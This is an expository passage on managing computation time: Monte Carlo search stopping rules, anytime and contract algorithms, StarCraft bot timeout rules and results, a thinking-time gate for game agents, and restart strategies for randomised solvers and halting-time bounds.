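Stockfish's rules have been tuned so much that it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Baier and Winands compared such rules one at a time in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2015). Monte Carlo tree search judges a move by playing many simulated games, called rollouts. It runs more rollouts for the moves that have done well so far, and when time is up it plays the move with the most rollouts. It can stop after any rollout and use the results of every rollout so far, whereas an alpha-beta search can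 use only its results for the first moves it has fully examined.

The test program, Orego, played Go on a 13×13 board against GNU Go, an older program that does not use rollouts. Orego had 30 seconds for each game and GNU Go had no time limit. Under the baseline rule, Orego divided its remaining time by the number of moves it had left to make, which it estimated from the number of stones on the board. Orego played 5,000 games with each rule.

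The most successful rule, called STOP, ends a search when the second-placed move is unlikely to catch up. Suppose Orego has completed 925 rollouts in half a second and has half a second left, so it can expect another 925. The leading move has had 600 rollouts and the next one 200, a gap of 400. The second move could still catch up if it got enough of the remaining rollouts, so a strictly safe rule would continue. But STOP assumes that only 40% of them, or 370, will go to the second move. That is less than the gap, so it ends the search.

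Because many searches end early, STOP can also plan longer ones. Baier and Winands multiplied the planned times by 2.5. They also tested earlier rules from Huang, Coulom and Lin's *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go* that gave more time to unstable decisions and to positions where the program was behind.

| Rule | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|
| Equal share for each expected move (baseline) | 25.5% |
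| Baseline, stopping only when no other move can catch up | 25.3% |
| Baseline with planned times multiplied by 2.5, no early stopping | 32.0% |
| Rules by Huang and colleagues | 35.3% |
| Stopping only when no other move can catch up, planned times doubled | 36.7% |
| STOP | 39.1% |

Stopping searches early did not help by itself. The time saved went to later moves, when much of the game had already been settled. Stopping early helped only when the program also planned longer searches, which gave the saved time to early moves. Multiplying the planned search times without any early stopping also helped, which suggests that part of STOP's advantage comes from moving time towards the opening.

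The rule of searching longer in losing positions supports the same conclusion. It did not help until Baier and Winands raised the threshold to include positions where the program's estimated chance of winning was between 50% and 60%, which means it wasn't behind. The rule may have worked mainly because it lengthened searches early in the game, when the estimates were still close to even.

A fixed time for every move did much worse than STOP. It won only 27.6% of games at the same average time per game, and needed 49 seconds per game, 63% more, to match STOP's result. Baier and Winands had chosen the settings in trial games against GNU Go, so the results could have reflected that opponent's weaknesses. But STOP also won between 59% and 64% of games against Orego with the older rules, on two board sizes and at several time limits. In other games against the baseline, STOP won 65.0% in Connect-4,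 58.2% in Breakthrough and only 54.8% in Othello.

### Anytime algorithms and the value of another second

Iterative deepening and Monte Carlo tree search are both anytime algorithms, a name that Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in 1988. An anytime algorithm usually improves its answer with more time, but it can also replace it with a worse one. For example, a search to depth 12 can replace a good move with a bad one whose refutation appears at depth 13. A route planner can avoid this by keeping the shortest complete route found so far, because it can measure a route's length exactly, while a chess engine can only estimate how good a move is.

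A performance profile shows how good an algorithm's answer is on average after each amount of time. A designer makes one by running the algorithm on many typical problems and recording the answer's quality at regular intervals. Suppose the average quality after *t* seconds is 10 × (1 − e^(−*t*/5)). It reaches 6.3 after five seconds, 8.6 after ten and 9.5 after fifteen. The rate of improvement after *t* seconds is 2 × e^(−*t*/5) per second, so each additional second adds less.

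If each second of delay subtracts 0.5 from the value of the result, the computation should stop when its improvement has slowed to 0.5 per second, which happens after 6.9 seconds. If each second subtracts only 0.1, it should run for 15 seconds. Until the stopping time, further computation adds more value than the delay removes, and afterward it adds less.

A system often chains several anytime algorithms. A robot might have two seconds to find obstacles in a camera image and then plan a path around them. Spending more time on finding obstacles gives the planner a better map but less time to plan. To divide the two seconds well, the designer needs a conditional performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the path for each combination of planning time and map quality. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys methods for controlling such combinations.

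Averages don't reflect what is happening in the current search. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed estimating the value of each further piece of computation. More computation has value only if it may change the choice of move. Suppose move A has an estimated 60% chance of winning and move B has 55%. Another second of search has a one in five chance of raising B's estimate to 70%, and otherwise A will stay ahead. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If using that second now would reduce the chance of winning later by one point, the engine should continue searching.

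But if B starts at 40% and could rise at most to 55%, the extra second cannot change the decision. The engine should stop, even though searching longer would make its estimate of B more accurate. STOP uses a rough version of this test, checking whether the second-placed move can still catch up. Stockfish's rules are even cruder. They treat a falling evaluation or a changing best move as a sign that more search may be worthwhile.

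An engine that looks only one second ahead can end its search too soon. If it takes two seconds to find out that B wins, neither second appears valuable on its own, and the engine stops before it finds the win. A program could consider longer sequences of computation, but there are many of them, and comparing them also takes time. Past a certain point, deciding whether to think takes longer than the thinking would have, so the test has to be quick and therefore approximate.

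### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

Some algorithms, called contract algorithms, must be given their running time in advance. For example, a planner with ten seconds might spend six building a detailed map and four finding a route on it. With twenty seconds, it would build a better map. If someone stops the ten-second plan after five seconds, the planner has an unfinished map and no route. This makes contract algorithms awkward to use when nobody knows the deadline.

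A simple schedule makes the algorithm interruptible. The system runs it for 1 second, then again from the start for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8 and so on. It stores the answer from each finished run and, when interrupted, returns the answer from the longest one. The worst moment for an interrupt is just before a run finishes, because all the time spent on that run is lost.

| Run in progress | Time at which it would finish | Longest finished run just before then | Its share of the elapsed time |
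|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second | 33% |
| 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 2 seconds | 29% |
| 8 seconds | 15 seconds | 4 seconds | 27% |
| 16 seconds | 31 seconds | 8 seconds | 26% |

Once the first run has finished, the longest finished run always accounts for at least a quarter of the elapsed time. If that run lasted *L* seconds, all the runs up to and including it took 2*L* − 1 seconds, and the next one takes 2*L*. The elapsed time is therefore less than 4*L* − 1 seconds until the next run finishes. So if longer contracts give answers that are at least as good, a computer four times as fast would fully make up for not knowing the deadline.

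Doubling is the best fixed ratio. If each run is *r* times as long as the one before, the elapsed time can approach *r*²/(*r* − 1) times the longest finished run. This is 4 for *r* = 2, and 4.5 for both *r* = 1.5 and *r* = 3. With a smaller ratio the system spends too much time on short runs, and with a larger one it loses more when an interrupt comes. No schedule on one processor has a worst case below 4. With two processors sharing the runs, the factor can fall to about 2.6.

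Information about the deadline can improve the schedule. For instance, if an interrupt never comes in the first ten seconds, the system should start with a ten-second run. Zilberstein's *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to order the runs optimally with or without knowledge of the probable deadline.

Iterative deepening can be seen as a schedule of this kind, because each search to a fixed depth gives no complete result until it ends. In the search without pruning, each run is 30 times as long as the one before, so the worst-case factor is 900/29, or about 31. If an interrupt came just before the end of depth 6, the engine would have examined about 754 million positions but would have only the depth-5 result, which was ready after 25 million. The large ratio keeps the repeated work small but increases the work that an interruption can waste, so it matters that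 engines prune heavily and can use the finished part of an interrupted search.

### When a partial answer is worth nothing

All these methods need a useful result to store before the computation ends. Suppose the delivery robot has to open a door with an unknown four-digit code. After 9,000 wrong attempts it has only 1,000 codes left to try, but the door is still shut. The performance profile of a single run is flat until the robot tries the right code, and then it jumps to the maximum. Running the search for 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, each time from the first code, would only repeat the same failures.

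A chess engine can also be interrupted before it has the answer it was asked for. If a user asks for a proof that White can force checkmate in five moves, an interrupted search may leave a strong move but no proof. How long to continue then depends on how likely the computation is to finish soon, as with the earlier cutoffs of 1 and 60 seconds. The fallback has to come from outside the computation. The robot, for example, could ring the caretaker or leave the parcel in the hall.

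## StarCraft bots that lose when they are slow

A chess engine can spend a minute on one move and a second on the next, but in the war game *StarCraft: Brood War* both sides act at once rather than in turns. The game advances about 24 frames a second, and units keep marching and shooting whether or not their player has given a new order. Programs that play the game, known as bots, connect to it through the BWAPI software library, which calls the bot's code every frame. The bot examines the units it can see, gives orders and returns control to the game.

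Some of this work takes a lot of computation. *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* (Churchill and Kelly, 2019) describes a bot, PurpleWave, that searches for routes around enemy threats whenever it retreats or moves a transport. A long call holds up the whole game, so a slow bot gains thinking time while its opponent waits. According to the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2024), an annual tournament attached to a research conference, such games are harder for AI than chess partly because players must act quickly. To preserve that difficulty, the organisers have to enforce a deadline from outside the bots.

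### Three limits on slowness

Under the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *Tournament Rules* (2025), a call should take at most 42 milliseconds, the length of one frame at normal speed. A bot loses the game if 1 frame takes more than 10 seconds, 10 frames each take more than 1 second, or 320 frames each take more than 55 milliseconds.

The 10-second limit catches a bot that has frozen or begun one enormous calculation. The 1-second limit catches repeated stalls, such as when a bot plans each whole attack in a single frame. The 55-millisecond limit catches bots that are often slightly slow, perhaps because they have a hundred units to control. If a big battle made every frame slow, the bot would lose after 320 frames, or about 13 seconds of game time.

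The limits are loose. A bot that took 54 milliseconds on every frame would lengthen the game by more than a quarter without penalty. It could also take almost 10 seconds on each of nine frames and almost a second on each of another 310, delaying the game by more than six and a half minutes, without losing.

Under this rule, the tournament software counts slow frames and ends the game when there are too many. It doesn't stop a slow computation or supply a fallback action, so a bot's author who wants a fallback has to build a second timer into the bot and set it to go off earlier.

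### How the organisers chose the numbers

In August 2011, the organisers announced in *timing restrictions* (foofoo, 2011) that calls should not exceed 42 milliseconds. An entrant asked what would happen to a bot that exceeded the limit once. The organisers first considered disqualification, but within an hour they had raised the limits and reduced the penalty to the loss of a game. The published version, *Revised Rules*, also raised the lowest threshold from 42 to 55 milliseconds.

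| Version | Frames above 10 seconds | Frames above 1 second | Slightly slow frames | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, 2011 | 1, not counting the first frame | 5 | 50 above 42 ms | Disqualification |
| Second proposal, 2011 | 2 | 10 | 200 above 42 ms | Loss of the game |
| Published rules, 2011 | 2 | 10 | 200 above 55 ms | Loss of the game |
| 2025 rules | 1 | 10 | 320 above 55 ms | Loss of the game |

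The 2011 rules don't explain the change to 55 milliseconds, but a margin protects a bot that aims to stop at 42 and stops slightly late, for instance because the operating system was busy.

The organisers had to time each call to enforce these rules. A BWAPI programmer added a function for this on the day of the announcement. It returns how long the bot spent in its last call, so it cannot measure a call that never ends.

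In the tournament, a bot called BroodwarBotQ analysed the terrain at the start of each game, and its author, Gabriel Synnaeve, had asked for plenty of time to do this. *Cumulative Tournament Results* (Churchill, 2011) reports that the bot often spent so long on the first frame that it timed out. Its opponents waited for 60 seconds at the screen for dropping an absent player, and Churchill's results program wrongly recorded them as having crashed. Churchill used the frame counts to correct the results, since the stalled bot never got past frame 0.

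Synnaeve had seen no crashes at home and thought it pointless to run his bot without its map analysis. By then the rules allowed a total of two minutes for the first ten frames, with at most one minute for any single frame. Churchill considered this generous, because entrants could have analysed the ten tournament maps beforehand and submitted the results with the bot.

Bots can also become slower as a tournament goes on. The current rules let them save notes about opponents between games, but time spent on files counts toward the time limits. A bot that writes a new file after each game may eventually have thousands to read, so it can pass its author's tests with an empty folder and time out a week later.

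### Who lost on time in 2021

In the 2021 tournament, 282 of 6,737 games, or 4.2%, ended because a bot exceeded the frame limits. Two of the ten bots, BananaBrain and McRave, accounted for 242 of these losses. The organisers ran the games at the fastest setting, and the last column of the table shows how many real seconds a minute of game time took on average in each bot's games.

| Bot | Place | Games won | Losses | Losses on time | Real seconds per game minute |
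|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stardust | 1 | 95.6% | 59 | 4 | 10.6 |
| BananaBrain | 2 | 79.7% | 274 | 97 | 19.4 |
| Dragon | 3 | 51.2% | 659 | 0 | 16.7 |
| McRave | 5 | 41.7% | 787 | 145 | 19.6 |
| Microwave | 7 | 40.7% | 800 | 30 | 11.9 |

BananaBrain lost 97 games on time, more than a third of its losses, but winning them all would not have put it first. Even if all 97 had been against Stardust, BananaBrain would have finished with 86.9% to Stardust's 88.4%. McRave would have come third if it had won all 145 games it lost on time, but would have stayed fifth if it had won them only as often as its other games.

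Average speed doesn't explain these losses. A frame in McRave's games took less than 14 milliseconds on average, including the game's own work and any waiting for the opponent. Dragon's games were nearly as slow, but Dragon never lost on time. McRave and BananaBrain must have had bursts of very slow frames, but the totals don't show which of the three limits the bots broke.

The totals also don't show how much the slow computations improved BananaBrain's play. It won 85.9% of the games in which it did not time out, and those computations may be part of the reason. If a faster version would have won less than 79.7% of all its games, then the slow computations helped overall, despite causing 97 defeats. Finding out would require running the same bot under several internal time limits for thousands of games, as Baier and Winands did with their Go program. The timed-out games may also have been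 unusual. Big armies need more computation, so in many of those games the bot may have been winning easily, or fighting a long battle that it was about to lose.

*AIIDE 2023* (2023), an analysis by the developer of the bot Steamhammer, reports that BananaBrain had overtaken Stardust by 2023, winning 84.54% of its games to Stardust's 83.43%. The analysis's tables don't count timeouts, so they give no basis for crediting BananaBrain's rise to faster code. *archive by month* (2023), by the same developer, reports that Stardust's results gradually worsened after round 50 and that BananaBrain went ahead only around round 145.

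### Fitting the work into a frame

Commercial games have the same problem and less time. At 60 frames a second, a frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, and the AI may get only a fifth of that. *More AI in Less Processor Time* (Wright and Marshall, 2000) describes a scheduler built at Sony for the PlayStation 2. The programmer sets a time limit for all AI work in a frame and gives each character a priority, and the scheduler divides the time in proportion to priority. With 3.3 milliseconds to share, a car with priority 60 would get 2 milliseconds, and two pedestrians with priority 20 would get about 0.7 each.

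A StarCraft bot can spread a long calculation over many frames, a technique called time-slicing. If it needed two seconds to analyse the terrain and did 30 milliseconds of the work per frame, it would finish after 67 frames, less than three seconds into the game. Until then it would have to play without the analysis. Time-slicing is riskier for finding a route through a battle, because the enemy may have blocked the path by the time the bot has found it.

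Other tasks don't need to run every frame. A footballer in a video game may look for a pass every frame but check his place in the formation only every other frame. This saves time on average, but several tasks may fall due in the same frame. Three tasks that run every 4, 6 and 8 frames coincide every 24 frames. Wright and Marshall suggest using prime numbers instead. At intervals of 3, 5 and 7 frames, the tasks coincide only every 105 frames, although each runs more often than before. The scheduler can also start a new character a frame or two late so that its work misses the busiest frames.

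When there is still too much to do, the scheduler cuts back on whatever matters least to the player. For example, if a truck is laying a mine on screen, the game has to move the truck and show the mine being dropped, but if nobody can see the truck, the game can skip the journey and just place a mine on the road. Wright and Marshall's test program could run 67 characters in full before the frame rate fell, or 169 if it ran some behaviours less often.

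In such a game, the world only has to seem believable to the player. A StarCraft bot faces an opponent who can take advantage of any unit it neglects. The bot can safely spend less time on a worker gathering minerals far from the fighting, but doing the same with a scout is riskier because the scout may be the first to see an attack.

Wright and Marshall's scheduler can't interrupt a behaviour that is already running, so a behaviour allowed 100 processor cycles may take 200. They decided against forced interruption partly because it can make poor use of the PlayStation 2's fast cache memory. When time runs out before every character has had a turn, the scheduler can begin the next frame with those it missed.

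Moving long calculations into the background gives firmer control. In *Beyond Framerate*, a conference talk from the game-software company Havok, Sunshine-Hill presents a system that runs them on idle processor cores and guarantees an exact limit on the AI's part of each frame. The main program starts a task and collects the answer some frames later. A StarCraft bot could try this, since the tournament's time limits apply to the call and its rules permit full use of the processor. But the background task would need its own copy of the game's state, and its answer would be several frames out of date.

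### Paying for thought in steps of the world

In some contests, slowness is a disadvantage even without a referee to penalize it, because the game continues while an agent decides. In a real-time strategy competition at IEEE CoG (2025), a conference on games, agents had 50 milliseconds per decision. Those that took longer did not forfeit the game, but their decisions were based on outdated information.

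*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) formally models this kind of situation. The world advances one frame at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has submitted. If there is none, it applies a fallback, usually doing nothing. The longer the agent deliberates, the more frames pass in which the world changes.

The agent has a slow way of choosing actions and a fast one. The slow one is an anytime algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network. The fast one, called the reflex policy, plays the network's first guess without searching and takes about 2 milliseconds. At each decision, a third component, the gate, picks a number of frames *k* from 1 to 4. The search runs for *k* frames while the reflex policy supplies the first *k* − 1 actions, and in the last frame the agent plays the result of the search.

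In Pac-Man with *k* = 4, for example, Pac-Man makes three reflex moves before the planned one. The search has to find a good move for where he will be by then, so it starts by simulating those three moves.

The gate learns from the game's ordinary rewards, with no added penalty for thinking. The value *V* of a state *s* at frame *t* satisfies

*V*(*s*ₜ) = E[*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(*k*−1) *r*ₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γ^*k* *V*(*s*ₜ₊ₖ)],

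where E is the average over possible outcomes and over the gate's choices of *k*, *r* is the reward in each frame, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a position worth 100 after one frame counts for 99 now. If no rewards arrive in the meantime, a four-frame plan must lead to a position worth at least 103.1 to do as well, because 0.99^4 × 103.1 is also about 99. The discount is the small part of the price. The larger part is whatever the ghosts do during the three extra frames, which the agent experiences in training.

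The gate itself adds almost no delay, because it is a small network that runs only once per decision.

Muppidi and colleagues tested the agent in Pac-Man, Snake and a version of Tetris in which pieces keep falling during the search. The search budget averaged 32 simulations per frame for every value of *k*, so the gate could not improve results through extra computation. They also tested the agent in Hex and Go with a clock, where the board stays the same during the search but each simulation uses one unit of the player's time. A player whose clock ran out had to continue without searching.

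| Game | Measure | Best fixed thinking time | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Points | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | Points | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | Points | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | Average score per game | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | Average score per game | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate also beat the best hand-written rules for dividing the available time, which scored 0.46 in Hex and 0.50 in Go. Its biggest gain came in Tetris, where the best fixed choice was three frames. The gate never chose three, but reacted within one frame on nearly empty boards and mostly took two or four on crowded ones.

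Muppidi and colleagues say that the gate plans deeply when the state is dangerous or constrained. That fits Tetris and Snake, but in Pac-Man the gate did the opposite. It reacted at once when a ghost was close and took four frames when the nearest one was far away. A mistake on a crowded Tetris board can do a lot of harm, but so can being three frames late when a ghost is in the next square. The gate has to balance how much a better move would help against how much the game will change before that move is ready.

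In another version of Hex, a player who ran out of time lost immediately, much as in the StarCraft tournament. Under this rule, the gate averaged 0.89 against an opponent that always ran 128 simulations per move. Muppidi and colleagues found this version easier because the gate could win largely by using its time cautiously while its opponents ran out, so they preferred the reflex fallback for their main experiments. When the penalty for lateness is harsh, the result can depend more on caution with the clock than on quality of play.

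The agent also worked without retraining when the game ran on one graphics processor and the search on another, so a slow search actually returned its result late. On the fastest hardware, an H100, searches in Tetris missed their deadline 0.014% of the time. On an older A40, the rate rose from 0.046% at 8 frames a second to 50.7% at 12.

In Pac-Man at 12 frames a second, 30.4% of searches on an A100 were late. The preprint attributes such misses to rare searches slower than the 95th percentile, but only 5% of searches can be that slow. It compares that percentile with the four-frame deadline, so many of the late searches may have been for shorter plans that missed earlier deadlines.

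The method needs an exact simulator of the game, because the search must correctly predict where the reflex moves will lead. A StarCraft bot can't see most of the enemy's units, so it would have to guess what the battlefield will look like when its plan is ready.

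## Randomised solvers that give up and start again

When a chess engine or a StarCraft bot runs out of time, it needs a fallback action. A procedure that makes random choices can instead abandon the run and start again with new ones. This can work even when a partial answer is worth nothing, because the next run may happen to finish sooner.

Solvers for timetables, delivery plans and circuit designs often fill in one value at a time. When nothing fits, they backtrack, which means they undo a recent choice and try something else. The answer is always correct, but the time needed to find it depends on luck.

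### One puzzle, ten thousand runs

Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, ran a solver 10,000 times on the same puzzle, an 11-by-11 grid in which each of 11 symbols had to appear once in every row and column, like a sudoku without the boxes. About 30% of the cells were already filled in. When several choices looked equally good, the solver picked one at random. The runs differed only in these random picks.

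Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. As more runs were added, the median stayed at 1, but the average never settled because occasional very long runs kept changing it.

Running times like these are heavy-tailed. The chance that a run lasts longer than *x* steps shrinks roughly as *x*^(−α), with α between 0 and 2, and very long runs are more common when α is smaller. If α is 1 or less, the average running time is infinite. Gomes and colleagues estimated α at 0.466 for this grid. At that rate, 72% of the runs that last *x* steps go on to last 2*x* steps, and 34% last 10*x*. By contrast, if a run had a 1% chance of finishing at every step, only about 1 in 23,000 of the runs that reached step 1,000 would reach step 2,000.

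Strictly speaking, the average for this solver is finite, because the solver would eventually run out of ways to fill the grid. But the number of ways grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, so for hard problems no run gets near that limit.

Gomes and colleagues suggest that the long runs come from early mistakes. If the solver puts a wrong symbol in one of the first cells and the conflict only appears in the opposite corner, it may try every arrangement of the cells in between before it corrects the mistake. A run that happens to begin with the difficult cells avoids this, because those cells largely determine the rest of the grid.

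### Choosing when to give up

A restart gets the solver out of an early mistake. On a larger, 20-by-20 grid, about 70% of single runs failed to finish within 300 backtracks. When Gomes and colleagues restarted the solver after every 4 backtracks, the failure rate for the same total of 300 fell to about 0.01%. We would expect roughly that rate from 75 independent attempts that each succeed about 12% of the time. Restarting removes the heavy tail because each attempt multiplies the chance of continued failure by the same fraction.

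In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out how to choose the cutoff. Let *F*(*s*) be the chance that a run finishes within *s* steps. If the program restarts after every *t* steps, the expected total time is

*E*(*t*) = (*t* − [*F*(0) + *F*(1) + … + *F*(*t* − 1)]) / *F*(*t*).

The numerator is the average length of one run. It equals *t* minus the sum in brackets, which is the average number of steps saved by finishing early. Each run succeeds with probability *F*(*t*), so the program needs 1/*F*(*t*) runs on average, which is why the formula divides by *F*(*t*).

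Suppose a run finishes at step 10 with probability one half and otherwise never finishes. Without restarts, the expected time is infinite. With a cutoff of 10, each run takes 10 steps and half of them succeed, so the expected time is 10 / 0.5 = 20. A cutoff of 20 gives (20 − 10 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 30, because every failed run wastes ten extra steps. With a cutoff of 9, the program never finishes.

Restarting can also help in the earlier example, where a procedure finishes in 1 second with probability 0.90 and otherwise takes a minute or never ends. If the delays come from the procedure's own random choices, restarting it every second until it finishes takes 1 / 0.90 = 1.11 seconds on average. At a penalty of 0.1 per second, the result is worth 9.89, compared with 9.30 for giving up after one second and taking the fallback.

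Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that when *F* is known, no strategy has a lower expected time than always restarting at the best fixed cutoff. That cutoff can be short. Gomes and colleagues tried several cutoffs with a solver called Satz on a problem of moving packages between cities by truck and plane.

| Cutoff in backtracks | Chance that one run succeeds | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
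| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With the best cutoff, 16, more than 99% of runs fail, but they are so short that the whole search takes 95 seconds on average. The original version of Satz, which makes no random choices, took 108 minutes. Doubling the cutoff to 32 adds 29% to the work, but cutting it to 4 makes the search about 80 times as long. When the best cutoff is uncertain, guessing somewhat too high is therefore safer here than guessing too low.

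These times leave out the work of finding the cutoff. To measure *F*, Gomes and colleagues ran the solver up to 10,000 times on a problem, which makes no sense for someone who needs only one solution. They couldn't measure it for a 16-team sports schedule, because a single run to 1,000,000 backtracks took about two hours and fewer than 40% of such runs succeeded. Instead, they found a cutoff of 50,000 backtracks by trial and error, and the solver then took 1.4 hours on average. They report that good cutoffs tend to be similar for problems of the same kind, so an airline that plans a new schedule every week could find a cutoff once and reuse it.

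### A schedule for unknown running times

If nothing is known about *F*, the program can vary its cutoff. The doubling schedule for contract algorithms, with runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, does badly here. In the example that finishes at step 10 or never, each run of 16 or more steps succeeds half the time. Each later run is therefore half as likely to be needed as the one before, but its cutoff is twice as long, so the expected total time is infinite.

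Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's universal sequence keeps returning to short runs:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Whenever the program has completed two runs of the same length, it does one twice as long. The first 15 runs are eight of 1 step, four of 2, two of 4 and one of 8, so each length gets 8 steps in total. Whatever the best cutoff is, some length in the sequence is close to it, and the program spends a fair share of its time on runs of that length.

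For every *F*, the universal sequence takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ, where ℓ is the expected time with the best cutoff. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) restates this result. The logarithm comes from the number of different run lengths among which the program divides its time. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also proved that no strategy chosen without knowing *F* can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement on this bound.

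The guarantee can still allow a lot of waste. In the example, the first run long enough to succeed is the 31st, which begins after 64 steps. The expected total is about 137 steps, nearly seven times the 20 steps needed with the best cutoff. If the designer counts in units of 10 steps instead, the first run is long enough and the expected total drops to about 22. Gomes and colleagues found that the sequence often reached useful lengths too slowly in practice. They point out that the analysis behind the sequence assumes no prior knowledge and unlimited time, whereas most users have solved similar problems before and have a deadline.

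Another schedule, by Toby Walsh, makes each run longer than the last by a fixed factor. Its expected time in the example is finite if the factor is below 2. But if nine runs in ten never finished, the factor would have to be below about 1.11, so choosing it requires some knowledge of *F* too.

### Where restarting gains nothing

A deterministic procedure takes the same steps every time it gets the same input. If it has not finished after 1,000 steps, every later run of 1,000 steps will stop at the same point. A procedure that needs 1,001 steps will therefore never finish if it is restarted after every 1,000. The same thing happens to a randomised program if the programmer resets its random-number generator to the same starting value before each run.

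Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) point out in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* that a deterministic solver can be seen as a single run of a randomised one. If it makes an unlucky early choice on a problem, it will make the same choice every time it runs on that problem. The remedy is to add randomness where it does little harm, such as in choosing between equally good options. The scoring rule in the solver Satz rarely produced a tie, so Gomes, Selman and Kautz treated all options within a set percentage of the top score as equal.

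For restarts to help, running times must also have a long tail, and Wörz and Lorenz prove that restarts are useful for algorithms with such running times. On a block-stacking problem, Gomes, Selman and Kautz found no heavy tail, and random choices with restarts only shortened the search from 30 minutes to 23. If a run is equally likely to finish at each step, however long it has lasted, restarting makes no difference. If the run makes steady progress, as when the robot tries door codes in order, restarting does harm.

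A solver can only establish that a problem has no solution by ruling out every possibility in a single run, and a short fixed cutoff always stops it before it finishes. Gomes, Selman and Kautz therefore raised the cutoff gradually, which makes the solver somewhat slower on solvable problems but ensures that it eventually finishes on unsolvable ones too.

### How much a long run tells an observer

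A solver can restart without knowing whether the old run would never have finished or was just slow by chance, but someone debugging it may want to know. How much they can learn from a long wait depends on how long runs normally take.

When Gomes and colleagues ran a randomised solver on a school timetabling problem, 5% of the runs were unfinished after 1,000,000 backtracks, although all of them would have finished eventually. If a programming error made 1 run in 100 endless, then out of 10,000 runs, 100 would be endless and 495 of the 9,900 normal runs would last beyond a million backtracks. A run that had passed a million would therefore be about five times as likely to finish as to be endless. If normal runs instead had a 1% chance of finishing at every backtrack, practically none would reach 2,000, and a run that did would almost certainly be endless.

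For programs in general, a long run seems to be much stronger evidence that the program will never halt, because Calude and Stay can compute a time after which a program still running is very unlikely ever to halt. D'Abramo's *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines* reaches a similar result under some general conditions. Whether Calude and Stay's result justifies short timeouts depends on what "most" means in their title, *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*.

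Calude and Stay pick a program of *N* bits uniformly at random and a time from a probability distribution fixed in advance. The chance that the program halts after time *T* is then at most the probability that the distribution gives to times after *T*. Under one of the distributions they consider, this bound falls below 1 in 1,000 after about ten steps plus a constant, whatever the program. Many ordinary programs halt only after billions of steps, so a figure like this mostly reflects the assumed distribution rather than how programs behave.

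Calude and Stay also have an argument, less reliant on the distribution, that long halting times are rare among all times. A simple count makes this plausible. The roughly one million 20-bit programs can halt at no more than about a million different times, which is at most about one in a thousand of the first billion steps. Calude and Stay add that a program's halting time has a short description, namely the program itself plus an instruction to count its steps. After roughly 2^(2*N*) steps, a program of *N* bits can therefore halt only at times that, like 2^1000, are much easier to describe than most numbers of their size.

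So probably no short program halts at a late moment picked at random. But a particular program could still halt at one of the exceptional late moments when some short program does.

### Programs that somebody chose

People often write programs that halt at exceptional moments, such as a one-line loop that counts to 2^1000 and then stops. An adversary who knows the cutoff can write a program that runs for one step longer. Because the cutoff for *N*-bit programs is computable, the adversary's program needs only the number *N* and a fixed set of instructions, which fit into *N* bits once *N* is large. If every program comes from this adversary, the timeout stops each one just before it would have halted, even though the timeout is almost never wrong about random programs.

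Designers don't try to defeat the timer, but their programs aren't random either. Most random strings of instructions crash, halt at once or get stuck in a tiny loop, and programmers discard programs like that. The programs they keep were written to do something useful, which may take a long time. Among these programs, it is common for a run to last a long time and then finish.

"Most" also depends on the programming language. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines whose tape ends on the left. Their method determines whether a machine halts, and the proportion of machines it works for approaches 100% as the number of states grows, mostly because the machines soon run off the end of the tape. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*,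 note that this argument fails when the tape is endless in both directions, and that the question remains open for such machines.

Small programs show the same dependence. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) examined every program of up to 84 bits for one simple machine and proved that any still running after 100 instructions would never halt. Yet the five-state Turing machine that halts after more than 47 million steps takes only about 44 bits to write down. A cutoff of 100 steps, which would lose no halting programs among those they examined, would stop this Turing machine long before it halted.

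A timeout can be defined without assuming a distribution over running times, as the wait until all but a small fraction of the programs that halt have done so. Bienvenu and colleagues express this wait in terms of the busy beaver function, which gives the perfect cutoff for programs of each size. If the fraction is small enough, the wait equals that cutoff, so no algorithm can compute it for every program length.

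Calude and Stay acknowledge the dependence on the machine and doubt that their method is practical. If a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture ran past the threshold without halting, one could take that as evidence for the conjecture. But the search program is *N* = 3,484 bits long on the machine they cite, so the threshold of roughly 2^(2*N*) would be more than 10^2,000 steps.

### An intelligence test that drops slow programs

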